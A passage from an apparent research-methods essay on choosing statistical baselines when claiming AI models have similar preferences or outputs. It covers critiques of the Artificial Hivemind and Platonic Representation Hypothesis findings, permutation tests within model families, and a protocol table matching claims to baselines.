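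*Utility Engineering* used Llama to simulate politicians. Simulated people are an easy substitute for real ones, but any preferences they inherit from the simulating model will distort the baseline.

### The same model measured twice

Noise limits how similar two measured vectors can be, so a model's agreement with itself across repeated measurements is an upper reference. The study of sentence choices is unusual because it includes both this reference and a human one on the same scale. Each score below is the share of chosen sentences that two choosers had in common, minus the share predicted from position and length.

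| Pair | Agreement beyond the baseline |
|---|---|
| Two simple text-ranking procedures (median) | −0.002 |
| Two human readers | 0.040 |
| Two models (median of 153 pairs) | 0.093 |
| GPT-4o, asked twice | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4, asked twice | 0.272 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.289 |

Although the measure could in principle approach 1, the score of 0.203 is 75% of GPT-5.4's score with itself on repeated measurement. It is also twice GPT-4o's score with itself, so one model's repeated measurement can't serve as the ceiling for every pair. Each pair needs a ceiling based on the reliabilities of its two models, as in the attenuation formula.

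These are choices of important sentences, not preferences over outcomes. The models also had the same instruction, while the readers highlighted passages for their own purposes, so some of the agreement between models may come from that instruction.

### What a stricter baseline did to the Artificial Hivemind

Research on how similarly models write shows how much a conclusion can depend on the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts. It converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed cosine similarities between the lists. Responses to the same prompt often scored above 0.8, while responses to unrelated prompts scored close to zero.

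Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that almost any two relevant answers to the same question would exceed this baseline, because they share a topic, a language and a format. They used a stricter baseline of responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. They identified different ideas both by clustering the number lists and by having Claude Fable 5 label the text.

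| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs in the original study | Not given | 61% |

A cosine above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses express the same idea. But the original pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so the stricter baseline reduced the effect without eliminating it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline comes from models' responses, so it could include a style that models share and people don't. They tried to collect human responses but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

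They also rejected the claim that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In data from the original study, 90.2% of responses used the river and 3.3% used weaving, which wasn't the second most common idea. Three clustering methods found between 4 and 44 clusters. The models' answers were very concentrated, but mostly on the river metaphor rather than in two clusters.

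Random utilities serve the same purpose in a preference study as unrelated prompts do here. A class shuffle is closer to the stricter baseline, because two models that agree only on what is good and what is bad are like two responses that share a topic but express different ideas.

### When the baseline rises with capability

A baseline can also differ between models and create a false trend. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks represent the world internally in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two problems with the evidence for this.

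Larger networks represent each item with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even between unrelated networks. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. The highest score expected by chance rises with the number of comparisons. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

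Gröger and colleagues corrected both problems with a permutation test. They shuffled which image went with which caption, repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, and found the score τ that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled each observed score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the trend largely disappeared. A measure of whether two networks agree on each item's ten nearest neighbors still had a correlation of about 0.85 with capability after calibration. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another but not on the overall arrangement.

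In a September 2026 follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion. They argue that the two measures differ in more than scale, because the neighbor measure uses only the identity of the related items, while the overall measure also depends on distances. They therefore added a measure that covers the whole set but doesn't compare distances. It joins each network's items into one tree by the shortest possible links, then calculates the share of links that the two networks have in common. After calibration, this measure also rose with capability. When they required the distances to match as well, the similarity weakened at both scales. With a rule that removes about 63% of the credit for a link whose distances differ by 10%, 39% of the local similarity and 35% of the global similarity remained.

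The first of the two original problems doesn't affect utility vectors, because every model's vector has the same number of entries. The second can arise when a researcher tries several prompts, personas or subsets of outcomes and reports the most similar result. In that case, every shuffled dataset should go through the same search. The follow-up also has a parallel in preferences, since models could converge on the order of outcomes without converging on the distances between them. Running the same permutation test on both a rank correlation and a Pearson correlation would help show whether models have converged on the distances or only on the order.

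The calibrated score also helps compare baselines. In the example with 120 outcomes, the correlation of 0.69 becomes about 0.64 after calibration with a full shuffle and about 0.08 with a class shuffle.

Permutation tests assume that the shuffled items are interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped items need a restricted shuffle. Suppose a list of 500 outcomes consists of 50 groups of ten near-duplicates, such as the same event in ten neighboring towns. Shuffling single outcomes would give a range of about −0.09 to 0.09 for the correlation between unrelated models, when it could be between about −0.28 and 0.28. Shuffling whole groups gives the correct range.

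### Testing a trend with capability

Testing the claim that similarity rises with capability requires a different shuffle, because pairs of models are not independent. A study of 23 models has 253 pairs but only 23 utility vectors and 23 capability scores. Each model appears in 22 pairs, so one unusual model changes 22 results at once.

Treating pairs of models as independent observations can be misleading. Suppose each model has some level of conventionality, and the similarity of two models is the sum of their levels. The correlation between similarity and combined capability over all 253 pairs is then exactly the correlation between conventionality and capability over the 23 models. A correlation must exceed 0.41 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with 23 independent observations, but only 0.12 with 253. If there is no real trend, a researcher who uses the lower threshold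 will still find a significant one more than half the time.

Models from the same family create another layer of dependence. The 14 Qwen models listed in the appendix of *Utility Engineering* are not 14 independent tests of what capability does. A shuffle that respects this works as follows:

1. Choose one statistic for the trend. For example, take all pairs from different developers and correlate their similarity with the lower of the two models' MMLU scores.
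2. Keep the utility vectors fixed and shuffle the MMLU scores among the models in each family. A Qwen model can receive only another Qwen model's score.
3. Give each model its new score in every pair where it appears, and recompute the statistic from the beginning.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate the p-value as before.

The same test works for the element-wise standard deviation. After each shuffle, the researcher finds each model's four new neighbors in MMLU score and recalculates the averages. The shuffled results therefore have the same overlap between neighboring groups that makes the published correlation of −97.6% hard to interpret.

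In a test of this kind, You and colleagues rearranged capability scores within three families of language models. The families had five, three and four models, which allowed 5! × 3! × 4! = 17,280 arrangements, and the team checked all of them. They applied each arrangement to every comparison at once because the same language models were compared with many vision models.

Small families limit what the test can detect. Five families of two models each allow only 32 arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.03. A family with one model adds nothing. The test also doesn't measure differences between families, such as whether the most capable developer's models are also the most typical. Comparing six developers would provide only six independent cases.

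Shuffling within families doesn't separate capability from release date if newer models are also more capable. One option is to shuffle only among models of different sizes that a developer released together. *The One-Word Census* used a similar control when testing for a trend with release order. When it compared only models of similar size, the trend's p-value rose from 0.042 to 0.42.

The study of sentence choices had the same difficulty. Agreement rose from 0.056 between pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 between pairs of 2026 models, but most of the 2024 models were open-weight and most of the 2026 models were closed. When the researchers tested four newer OpenAI models, agreement didn't rise steadily with release date, but those models came out within a few months, so a slower trend could still exist.

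Even a significant result shows only that measured similarity correlates with capability. The correlation could arise because weaker models answer more noisily, which lowers their measured similarity. To test this, researchers can simulate models whose true preferences are all equally similar, add the noise measured in each real model, and compute the trend. If the real trend is no steeper than the simulated one, noise is enough to explain it.

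### A protocol for each kind of claim

Researchers should fix the outcomes, classes, similarity measure and trend statistic in advance, then pick the baseline that matches the claim.

| Claim | Baseline to beat | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| These two models have similar preferences | Outcomes shuffled within classes, with obvious sequences held in place | Similarity on contested items and each model's reliability |
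| These two models share something specific | The common profile of models from other developers | The number of pairs tested |
| Models are more alike than people | Individual people and averages of separate groups, all answering the same questions | How many answers each person and model gave |
| Models form separate groups | Simulated models from a single group, clustered in the same way | Whether the groups reappear on other outcomes |
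| More capable models are more alike | Capability scores shuffled within families, and simulated models with equal true similarity but realistic noise | The trend for pairs from different developers, on contested items |
| Newer models are more alike | Release order shuffled within each developer's models of similar size | Whether every model answered the same questions |
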